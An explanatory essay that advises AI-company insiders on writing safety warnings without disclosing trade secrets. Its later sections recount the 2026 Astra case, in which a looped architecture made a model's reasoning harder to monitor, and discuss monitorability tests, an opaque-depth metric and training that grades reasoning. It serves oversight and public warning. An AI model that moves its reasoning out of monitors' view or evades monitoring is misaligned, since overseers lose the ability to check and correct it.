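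Graves and Katyal argue that information about corporate negligence or wrongdoing fails the usual tests for a trade secret because competitors can't use it in their own business. They concede that a competitor may gloat over a rival's disgrace or spread the news as marketing, but they deny that this is economic value in the statutory sense. They also distinguish an event from the information behind it. A chemical's formula may be a trade secret, but the fact that a company let the chemical leak into a river is not. Similarly, the late training step in the memo may be a trade secret, but the failure to test its effects properly is not.

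The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, applies similar reasoning to documents. AIWI's *AI Companies* calls on the companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and argues that these contain procedures and legal guarantees, not algorithms or business strategies. The argument serves AIWI's campaign, but OpenAI has published its policy, and it is hard to see what a competitor could have built with it.

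The wording of the federal definition is a weak point for this argument because it refers to the value that another person could obtain from the "disclosure or use" of the information. A competitor whose sales staff tell customers about the skipped tests profits from disclosure without using the fact to build anything. Read literally, the definition could turn many scandals into trade secrets, since a rival or an investor betting against the company's shares can often profit from exposing them. Graves and Katyal reply that the value must be competitive, which fits the purpose of the law better, but a judge could reject that interpretation.

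An insider outside the United States may have less legal text to rely on. According to *Independent Economic Value* (Hrdy, 2023), the main international agreement on intellectual property and the European Union's directive both require that information have "commercial value because it is secret", a phrase that does not mention competitors.

### Court decisions on unlawful and embarrassing conduct

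Few courts have ruled directly on whether misconduct can be a trade secret, and the fullest discussion comes from a tax case. Jim Alderson was chief financial officer of a Montana hospital. In 1990 Quorum, which had taken over the hospital's management, told him to keep two sets of cost reports, one for the auditors and a more aggressive one for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. He refused, and Quorum fired him. He then sued under the False Claims Act, which gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. His share of one settlement, with a Quorum affiliate, was about $27 million.

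Alderson's family wanted to pay tax on this money at the lower capital gains rate, so they had to show that he had exchanged property for it. They argued that the property was his secret information about the fraud. In *Alderson v. United States* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected the argument. Quorum's executives also knew about the fraud, so Alderson could not stop them from revealing it. More broadly, the judge reasoned that a trade secret requires reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that there is "no objectively 'reasonable' method for concealing information about ongoing illegality".

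This helps insiders less than it seems to. The family had also argued that the information was valuable to the company only while it stayed secret, because the government would sue if it came out. The judge could have replied that avoiding a lawsuit is the wrong kind of value, but decided the point on secrecy instead. So the decision supports answering "no" to the question about guarding, but not to the one about competitors. It also covers only illegal conduct, and a company that cuts its tests from four weeks to five days may not be breaking any law.

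In *James Alderson v. United States* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the lower court's result but did not adopt its reasoning about trade secrets. It ruled as it did because Alderson had no right to exclude others from the information and had not sold it.

Some earlier decisions did support the district court. In 1972 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an oil company's confidentiality agreement that would have hidden evidence of slanted drilling into a competitor's oilfield. In 1993 a federal judge in New York held that disclosures of wrongdoing are not revelations of trade secrets that an agreement can forbid. But in 1979 a New York state trial court held that an airline's improper payments were its trade secrets and that the airline could stop an auditor from telling the media about them. The Californian judge called that opinion thinly reasoned and disagreed with it.

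The argument from value is weaker in New York. As of 2021, according to Graves and Katyal, it was the only state that had not adopted the uniform trade secrets statute. Its courts still used an older test that weighs what the information is worth to its owner as well as to competitors, and keeping a skipped safety test secret can be worth a lot to the owner.

Courts have come closer to the question of value in cases about conduct that was embarrassing but not necessarily unlawful. When women sued Microsoft for sex discrimination, the company tried to keep its workforce diversity figures from the public. The court-appointed official who examined the claim in 2018 found it "very persuasive" for Microsoft's diversity strategies but "less persuasive" for the raw figures. Graves and Katyal cite an account in which the ruling distinguished information that competitors could use to improve their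 business from information that could only harm a reputation, which is very nearly the distinction in the third question.

Other decisions concern the Freedom of Information Act, which lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial" information. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes two of them. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that the risk of public scrutiny did not by itself make the names of companies supplying an execution drug "commercial". In 2021, a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim about customers' complaints over Juul's e-cigarettes.

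In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit likewise held that federal contractors' workforce diversity data was not commercial information, so the department had to release it, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025) explains. None of these three decisions applied the definition of a trade secret, but they suggest that a fact about a company does not become business information just because the company fears bad publicity.

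### The case for treating governance facts as trade secrets

A company's lawyers could first point out that courts have demanded little value. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) describe the modern value requirement as a low bar. McGuireWoods' *For What It's Worth* (2023) quotes their complaint that some courts have in effect removed it from the statute by accepting "weak inferences" in place of evidence. IPWatchdog's *When Failure Becomes an Asset* (2017) says "even the slightest competitive value" is enough. Graves and Katyal themselves admit that owners can usually satisfy the requirement by showing they put effort into the information.

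In United States v. Jin, a 2013 criminal case, a federal appeals court also read the law broadly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* (2013), the court held that information can have independent economic value even if nobody can turn that value into money, and that the possible injury to the owner can go beyond traditional competitive harm. Injury to the owner is a separate element of the crime from the existence of a trade secret, so although a company could argue that it includes harm to its reputation, reading it broadly doesn't by itself widen the definition of a trade secret.

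Courts may also be getting stricter about whether a secret has value. In *The Value in Secrecy*, Hrdy (2022) found that some federal courts had begun to reject weak claims of value. She argues that secrecy alone doesn't prove value, since a company's best-kept secret may be worthless to its industry. A year later, the law firm McGuireWoods warned that trade secret owners should be ready to "show their work".

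The strongest contrary argument doesn't depend on a lenient standard for trade-secret status, because many governance facts are closely related to information that would meet even a strict one. A method for fitting four weeks of tests into five days could be well worth copying, and a competitor would have obvious uses for a release plan. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify, and Giri, Pastor and Freed discuss how economists can estimate its value in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*.

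A capable lawyer could therefore describe most of the memo as trade secrets. The lawyer could call the shortened tests "our accelerated evaluation process", the overruled objection "internal findings on which safeguards don't work", and the early launch date "release strategy".

Companies have made weaker arguments than these. IBM argued that a former employee's knowledge of its diversity data would hurt its ability to compete if she went to work for Microsoft. When CNN asked twenty technology companies for their diversity figures in 2011, seventeen refused. CNN then asked the Department of Labor, but several companies objected, and the department released data from only five. Companies have even resisted the release of injury statistics. The government relayed one warning that competitors could use the figures to estimate a company's insurance costs and outbid it. In the two injury cases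 that Graves and Katyal describe, the judges rejected such claims, partly because the department's rules already let employees see and share the figures.

Buccafusco and colleagues expect this kind of argument to keep coming back. Hrdy has proposed that only value in the competitive market should count, not reputational value. They reply that the line would be hard to draw and easy to manipulate, because information can matter to competitors, damage a reputation, or do both, depending on its exact content. Often nobody can tell which until someone discloses it.

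They also conclude that a fact can be a trade secret even if it matters for safety. Every part of the legal test measures the value of secrecy to the owner, not the harm it does to others. A mining company's recipe for the fluid it pumps underground remains a trade secret even if the fluid is poisonous. Likewise, the late training step in the memo would still be know-how even if it made the model dangerous.

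The contrary case shows that a governance fact can be a trade secret. Dickinson, in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, gives another reason not to claim otherwise. He criticises courts for letting owners prove value with their own development costs, and equally for letting opponents defeat it with categorical arguments about which types of information "count". Saying that governance facts don't count would be such an argument. The insider has a stronger argument in asking what a competitor could do with a particular statement.

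The decisions on that narrower question are fairly encouraging. Redescription helped Microsoft with its strategies and much less with its figures. The safest statement therefore reports a single past event, and the risk grows as the statement explains how the company does something or what it plans to do next. For example, an insider can more safely say "The company cut its tests to five days", but should leave out that it now has one model grade another's answers, because that describes a method.

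The company might instead claim the memo as a whole, since a combination of facts can be a trade secret even if no single fact is. Graves and Katyal expect companies to try this with collections of diversity or injury data. They answer that the law protects a combination only when its parts work together as a "unified process", as the steps of a manufacturing method do. Four complaints about one launch don't work together in this way, and a competitor couldn't build anything by combining them.

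### When secrecy runs out

The launch date stops being a trade secret once the company announces it. If the company announces on April 7 that the model will come out on April 14, the insider can add the date to the memo that afternoon. A federal court in Florida reached a similar result over golf scores in 2002, in a case the Californian court discussed in Alderson. The professional golfers' association had a property right in the live scores it compiled during a tournament, but it lost that right once the scores were in the public domain.

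Some information loses its value while it is still secret. A model's score of 71 percent may interest competitors at first, but not two years later, when every leading model scores higher. Hrdy lists timing among the reasons a claim of economic value can fail. The company could still invoke a confidentiality agreement, which is a separate problem.

Know-how that a company has abandoned can still be a trade secret. As IPWatchdog recounts, the law once protected only information in "continuous use" in a business, so a company had no claim to records of abandoned experiments. Today potential value is enough. If the company in the memo dropped its late training step in May, a competitor could still learn from the step or from the reasons for dropping it.

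Waiting for a secret to expire leaves less time to warn people before the release, when a warning is most useful. In this example, an insider who waited for the announcement would have only a week before the launch. The insider doesn't need to wait, since none of the first four statements contains the date.

The statement about the security flaw loses most of its danger once the company has fixed the flaw, provided that no other server has the same one. If staff had reported the flaw in February and the company left it open until April, the insider could then say so without explaining how it worked. That delay is a governance fact and might belong in the public warning. The insider should therefore date every answer in the table and recheck them all on the day the warning goes out.

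## Checking what a harmless-looking fact tells a competitor

An insider can catch the obvious trade secrets by imagining a rival's head of engineering reading each statement on its own, but a good engineer would also ask why each statement is true. Suppose the insider writes that the company skipped a review because a new training method had worked so well. Even without a description of the method, competitors now know that it exists and works, which may be the most expensive part to find out. A complaint that the company went back to its old method without repeating the safety tests suggests that the new one failed. "The testers got the finished model only on March 3" shows how far along the project was. And if the insider names a colleague who objected, and that colleague has published on only one subject, competitors can probably guess what the work involves.

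### Knowledge of what does not work

Lawyers call knowledge of failed approaches "negative know-how". Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) traces its legal recognition to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979. Giri and colleagues quote the Act's official comment, which covers "lengthy and expensive research" proving that a process will not work.

Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* points out that knowledge of what doesn't work is hard to classify as either a company's secret or an employee's own skill. Thomas Edison supposedly said he had found 10,000 ways that won't work. If his assistant had left for a competitor, the competitor could have started at attempt 10,001, but it is less clear how a court could have protected the failed attempts.

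A study of drug companies offers some evidence of how much competitors gain from hearing about a failure. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied development projects from 1997 to 2014, concentrating on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a competitor dropped a drug that used the same technology in the same disease market, companies became more than twice as likely to abandon their own project. If the technology was the same but the market was different, the rate of abandonment rose by 18 percent. If only the market was the same, the news made no difference on average. Krieger roughly estimates that learning from competitors redirected more than two billion dollars of research spending.

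So the companies reacted when they could tell which technology had failed. An insider at an AI company can write "the safeguard failed" with much less risk than "the safeguard that filters the training data failed". AI companies may react less strongly than drug companies, because they can repeat many experiments in days, while a clinical trial can take years.

Safety warnings often include negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work, because safety tests exist to find failures. A competitor that learns a safeguard doesn't work may build a safer product, which would benefit the public. But the competitor's gain also gives the information economic value, which can support a trade secret claim against the insider.

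Competitors can learn from silence too. In Krieger's model, a company that hears no news of a rival's failure becomes more confident that the technology works. Similarly, a warning that describes problems with three of a company's four training methods gives competitors a reason to try the fourth.

### How far one statement moves a competitor

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why some hints matter and others don't. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A rival thinks a new training method has a 20 percent chance of working and will invest in it only if the chance rises above 50 percent. The odds are the chance that the method works divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they start at 20/80, or 0.25. The rule then says:

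new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a statement would be if the method works with how probable it would be if the method doesn't.

A rival learns little about whether a company has a good new method from the statement "The company cut its dangerous-capability tests from four weeks to one." Companies in a hurry cut tests whether or not they have such a method, though perhaps slightly more often if they do. If the probability of a cut is 33 percent with the method and 30 percent without it, the ratio is 1.1. The odds that the company has the method rise from 0.25 to 0.275, which is a chance of about 22 percent (0.275 divided by 1.275), and the rival changes nothing.

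Now suppose the insider had written "The company cut its tests after the new method doubled our scores." This sentence might have a probability of 40 percent if the method works and 5 percent if it doesn't, because scores sometimes double for other reasons and a method that suits one company's models may not suit another's. The ratio is 8, so the odds that the method works rise to 2, or a chance of about 67 percent, and the rival invests. Both versions report that the company shortened its tests, so the rival changes its plan only because this one also gives the cause.

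Nobody can measure these ratios for a real warning, but an insider can ask whether a sentence would be about as likely to be true if the method had failed. If so, competitors can learn very little about the method from it. A competitor already close to a decision might still act on a very small clue. For example, the bare statement about the tests would move a competitor that started at 49 percent to 51 percent. The insider can't know which competitors are that close, so a low ratio makes a change of plan unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

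### Harmless pieces that add up

Suppose the insider leaves out the doubled scores but mentions that the training team received extra computing power in February, that the company postponed another model, and that managers told the testers to expect better results. Suppose also that each of these facts is twice as likely if the new method works as if it doesn't. The first raises the rival's estimate to 33 percent and the second to 50 percent, which is still not enough to invest. The third raises it to 67 percent. Together the three hints multiply the odds by 8 (2 × 2 × 2), the same effect as the sentence about doubled scores.

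An insider who checked the three facts separately would have cleared them all. The insider therefore also needs to check the warning as a whole, together with what is already public. If the press had reported the computing power and the postponed model, the remark about the testers alone would have been enough to make the rival invest.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the hints are independent, meaning that once the rival knows whether the method works, learning one hint doesn't change how likely the others are. If a single decision both moved the computing power and postponed the other model, multiplying their ratios overstates how much the two facts together reveal.

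American courts use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that harmless pieces of information can add up to a secret. The theory comes from national security cases. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled against a former CIA employee who wanted to publish an exposé of the agency, reasoning that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may mean a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Government agencies later used the same argument against requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of certain researchers and of the institutions where they had worked, because a knowledgeable observer could deduce the person from the place. Similarly, if an insider replaces a colleague's name with "the only virologist on the testing team", a knowledgeable reader could still identify the colleague.

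Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a fact about the world, but that people usually put it forward as an argument. In a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined how agencies had used the theory. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but thought that agencies applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and invited abuse.

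In an interview that year for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said the reasoning could extend to "pretty much anything". An agency only has to suppose that some unknown adversary might use a fact in some unknown way, and the person asking for the fact can hardly prove otherwise. His worst example was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public and the court accepted this without examining what any particular hearing might reveal. Pozen knew of only one Freedom of Information case in which an agency had made this argument and lost. In that case, Gerstein v. Department of Justice, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could carry out without immediately telling the target. The government said adversaries could adapt to the pattern. The court did its own analysis, found the claim too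 weak, and ordered the release.

An AI company could use the mosaic argument to object to any safety warning. Weak hints add up slowly, though, which partly answers that objection. If each of the four publishable statements in the twelve-statement memo had a ratio of 1.1, together they would move the rival from 20 percent to about 27 percent. It would take fifteen independent statements of that strength to pass 50 percent. A company with a real mosaic problem should be able to say which pieces fit together and what a competitor would do differently after seeing them. Pozen similarly thought courts should defer to plausible mosaic claims but still review them independently.

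### What to take out and what it costs

The details that help competitors most are often unnecessary to the safety claim. For example, an insider might write, "On March 3, after the new training method doubled our scores, the head of the reasoning group persuaded the chief executive to cut the dangerous-capability tests from four weeks to one."

| Detail | What a competitor could infer | Safer wording | What the warning loses |
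|---|---|---|---|
| The cause (doubled scores) | The new method works | None; leave it out | The company's motive |
| The date (March 3) | The model was nearly ready by then | "Before the release" | An easy way to find the record |
| The person (head of the reasoning group) | The method probably concerns reasoning | "A senior manager" | A witness whom an investigator could question |
| The figures (four weeks and one week) | Almost nothing | Keep them | Nothing, since they stay |

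The sentence becomes "Before the release, a senior manager persuaded the chief executive to cut the dangerous-capability tests from four weeks to one." It is still a specific accusation, but removing the motive lets the company more easily offer an innocent reason for the cut, and removing the date makes the accusation easier to deny. Keeping the order of events often makes up for a missing date, because a reader needs to know that the company cut the tests before the release but seldom needs to know the exact day.

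Some warnings have to include the cause of the danger. With OpenAI's Astra, the technique itself was the reason for alarm, so leaving it out would have left no warning.

Rewriting a sentence is also better than blacking out part of it. Competitors who read "The company cut its tests after [removed]" can try to guess what happened, and the word "after" tells them it came before the cut. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what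 they covered.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, so readers lost evidence but not the finding. Removing a number can do more damage. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

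The public wording may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. An insider can avoid misleading readers this way by reading the shortened warning as a stranger would and asking whether the danger looks larger or smaller than the full facts justify. If it does, an approximate figure may be enough to correct that impression. "Close to two" would have given competitors little more than "not yet two" did.

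### What competitors already know

This check depends on guessing what competitors already believed, which insiders are badly placed to do. A method that everyone at work has discussed for months can feel like common knowledge even if no competitor has heard of it. Insiders can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a company that marks nearly all its documents confidential teaches its staff to think of everything in them as secret. Insiders also know whether the method worked, so it is hard for them to judge how a hint looks to someone who doesn't.

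Even specialists misjudge what is public. Many people were surprised when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model) had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. In Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. An insider who took people's surprise as a sign that the speedup was secret would have been wrong. A warning that repeats an overlooked sentence from a system card may well change what competitors do, but the company can hardly claim that the sentence was a trade secret.

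Competitors also differ in what they already know. A leading laboratory may have tried the same method a year ago, while a smaller company would learn a lot from hearing that it works. The insider should therefore consider what the warning would reveal to the least informed competitor that has the resources to use the information.

The best person to check a draft is an engineer who understands the field but doesn't know the company's secrets. After the engineer reads it, the insider can ask them to guess the company's methods and say how confident they are. If the guess is confident and correct, the draft still reveals too much. But showing someone the draft is itself a disclosure, so the insider should first ask a lawyer how to consult the engineer. Pasting the draft into a commercial chatbot is a bad substitute because it sends the text to an AI company, possibly a competitor or the employer.

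With the company's consent, an outside reviewer can see both the public and private versions of a report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not overrule a redaction, but it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

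## Deciding what to say when the danger lies in the technique itself

When a model's design is itself the hazard, as with OpenAI's Astra, an insider has to choose how much of the design to describe. The public record of what followed the Astra disclosure in 2026 is unusually full.

### The Astra disclosure

A language model can get only so far in a single step of computation, a distance researchers call its depth. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model gets further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input for the next step. These notes form its chain of thought, which monitors read. Recurrent depth lets a model get further between notes by running the same layers repeatedly. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice.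 It works roughly like a 44-layer model but stores the weights for only 22 layers.

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The report relied on one unnamed person who knew about the model's development. According to the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from the same month, the reporters wrote that the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might adopt the technique and take it much further.

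Many safety researchers reacted more strongly. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning when he led Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He noticed that OpenAI seemed to have limited the technique, but feared that the company would scale it up.

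Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race toward AI that can't be monitored. He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

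The single number reassured some people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, had called the news "very bad if true" but now wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

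OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and added that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop in monitorability among the seven most important facts about the launch but does not mention the architecture. The company also wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* points out that it did not define that limit.

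Three days later Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes and did not include architecture among them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at managing their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

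### Three levels of statement

OpenAI and the anonymous source described the same model at different levels of detail. An outcome statement gives the effect on people who have to rely on or oversee the model. A statement about the kind of cause explains in general terms what produced that effect. An implementation statement describes what an engineer would have to build, starting with the name of the technique.

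| Hazard | Outcome | Kind of cause | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's design | The model's reasoning is harder to monitor | Part of the reasoning no longer appears as text | Recurrent depth, the layers it repeats and the number of passes |
| A harmful training step | The model's written reasoning has become a poor guide to its behaviour | The company graded the reasoning itself during training | The tasks, the grading rule and the stage of training |
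| A secret test | The model failed at a level where the company had planned to stop | The type of danger the test looks for | The test's premise, prompts and scoring |

Competitors can learn very little from the outcome of the Astra case, since a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor for many reasons. A company might repeat layers, feed a model's internal states back to it in place of words, or train a stronger model that needs fewer notes. Knowing the kind of cause narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the technique. Knowing the technique's name leads engineers to particular papers. The leak disclosed the name but little about the implementation.

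An insider can make a statement about the kind of cause more precise by adding a number. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one that companies could disclose. It measures the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary model, the proposal gives this approximation, which rounds each logarithm up to a whole number:

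depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the size of the model's internal state, and context length is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it can take in. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072. The bracket is then 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the company runs all the layers twice, the depth doubles to 10,320. An ordinary model with 120 layers and the same width and context length has the same depth, so a competitor who saw only that number could not tell whether the company had repeated any layers.

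An extreme depth figure no longer conceals the architecture. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, so a figure of 100,000 would strongly suggest an unusual architecture. The measure can also overstate the concern, as Redwood concedes it does for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high figure comes from long chains of very light computation. Even so, a rough number would have been useful in the first hours of the Astra dispute. Pachocki's "factor of two" was a number of this kind, and since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released that model, competitors could not derive a design from it.

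### Which level each concern needed

Someone judging whether OpenAI should release Astra needed to know how much harder it was to monitor and whether other safeguards made up for the loss. The system card gave some of this information by comparing Astra with Sol and explaining that the monitoring OpenAI used in practice covered the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The leak gave a cause but hardly any indication of how large the effect was, so readers had to guess. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that many expected a model much harder to monitor than the one OpenAI released.

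But outcome information is only as good as the tests behind it. The researcher Alex Mallen thought excellent tests of monitorability might be enough to reassure outsiders, but that nobody had such tests yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had limited time with Astra and could not complete part of its assessment. When tests are this uncertain, the kind of cause gives a separate reason for caution. The exact number of passes would probably have added little for anyone judging this release.

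Arguing for industry-wide limits also did not require all the details in the leak. More than a year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, had argued for protecting readable reasoning without revealing any company's design. Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A warning that a leading company had begun to move reasoning out of the text would have made this request more urgent without naming the technique.

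What the industry should limit depends on why monitorability fell, and the cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, who had been investigating it at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence. He did not think architecture was responsible, or that OpenAI had directly trained the model to change its written reasoning. He reported that across several generations, the models' control over what they wrote was strongly correlated with how much they could do without writing at all.

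*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but doubts that it explains all of it. The fall was larger than earlier trends suggested, apparently nobody had predicted it, and OpenAI had changed the architecture at least once. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. That consistency is only weak support, and Korbak had data that his critics lacked. But he was explaining his own employer's model, and nobody outside the company could check his explanation.

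If Korbak is right, a limit on architecture would miss most of the problem, and companies would need a limit on measured monitorability. If architecture matters more than he thinks, a cap on depth would help, and a company can calculate depth before it starts training. An insider with the results of an internal comparison could have contributed more to this debate than the leak did. For example, the insider could have said, "In the company's own tests, most of the fall came from a design choice." That would have been very useful to anyone drafting a limit, and it names no technique.

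Only one of these concerns, predicting what competitors would copy, required the technique's name. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt looped designs and extend them until nobody could read the reasoning. A forecaster can't estimate how quickly a technique will spread without knowing which technique it is, but naming it may also help it spread.

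The name itself was hardly a secret. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old* traces the idea to work at DeepMind in 2016 and Google Brain in 2018. Academic researchers published a recurrent-depth model, with its weights and training code, in February 2025. The 2025 position paper cited that work as a risk to monitorability. Nanbeige's developers described their looped model five weeks before the leak.

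So the secret was that OpenAI used the technique in a frontier model. The two recent public models had only about 3 billion weights, which left open whether the technique was worthwhile at a much larger scale. Knowing that OpenAI had gone ahead has some value to a competitor with doubts, though far less than a working recipe. A forecaster could have guessed much of this from public sources alone. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power, so it would have been reasonable to predict that some large company would try the technique.

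### Whether the source should have named the technique

Some of the people most committed to keeping AI reasoning readable thought the leak did harm. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were not the source of the leak and that the article reporting it had undermined their work on cross-company limits. They did not explain how, but Pachocki's reply suggests one possible explanation: companies have less reason to limit themselves if they believe OpenAI has already abandoned readable reasoning.

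Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more broadly that publishing technical methods for frontier models helps capabilities spread. He wanted people to disclose such methods only when the public interest is extraordinary, and only after intense private debate. This concern is sensible for unpublished methods but weaker for a technique whose code had been public for a year and a half.

Others thought that outsiders needed to know more. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, thought the panic was misguided and rejected the claim that Astra reasoned in "neuralese", meaning AI reasoning that people can't read. But he wanted independent experts to scrutinise companies' architectural decisions and give the government and the public their candid views, much as auditors do with company accounts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, and added that until such scrutiny exists, people will keep arguing on social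 media with poor information. *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and defends the alarm, arguing that a loud reaction to the apparent breach of a sensible taboo is about the best a community can do without trustworthy information.

Naming the technique also calmed some readers. The commenter xuan pointed out that researchers had known about looped models for years, and that a model using the technique still reasons in writing but can do somewhat more between notes. This turned out to describe Astra well. Someone who had heard only that "part of the reasoning no longer appears as text" could not have looked up the papers and might have imagined something worse.

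The source could probably have raised most of the concern without naming the technique. A warning might have read: "Part of the reasoning in OpenAI's next model no longer appears as text. The company has kept this part small, but no published rule limits how far it can go." These two sentences describe the hazard, its approximate size and the lack of a published limit. A reporter would have found them harder to check, and OpenAI could have dismissed them more easily. But they would have given competitors less encouragement, and OpenAI could still have answered with the same number.

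### When the outcome is enough

A warning can describe only the outcome if its readers can act without knowing the cause. A board can delay a release because a model has become harder to monitor, and a customer can decide not to give that model access to sensitive systems. The outcome is also what a company is most likely to publish. From September 3, an insider could quote OpenAI's statement about monitorability without disclosing anything.

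Outsiders can sometimes discover the outcome for themselves once a model is on sale. The day Astra came out, Greenblatt wrote in a post that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). But OpenAI chose not to offer the public a mode with written reasoning switched off, which would have made the ability easier to study.

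If the main danger lies in the next model, a warning needs to state the kind of cause as well as the outcome. Monitorability will probably keep falling gradually if the cause is that models are getting smarter, but it could collapse in a single release if the cause is a design that the company can extend at will. Both causes can produce the same test result today, so readers can't predict what comes next from that result alone.

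Readers also need to know what kind of cause produced the danger if the remedy is to change or forbid a design, or if the company has explained the outcome wrongly. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI told reporters that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional. If an insider knew of a document in which managers had accepted this loss in exchange for lower costs, repeating that the reasoning was harder to monitor would not rebut the company's explanation. The insider could rebut it by saying "Managers knew that the design would hide some reasoning and approved it," which is mostly a governance fact.

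Implementation details are necessary when somebody has to reproduce the fault, repair it or independently measure its size. Engineers and auditors do that work, so the details seldom belong in a public warning.

### A training step that causes bad behaviour

Training can also make a model's reasoning less trustworthy. Pachocki says that OpenAI tries to train its models on the results of their reasoning without supervising the reasoning. If nobody grades the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to make it look good. *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions that Anthropic accidentally broke this kind of separation and disclosed the mistake in a risk report.

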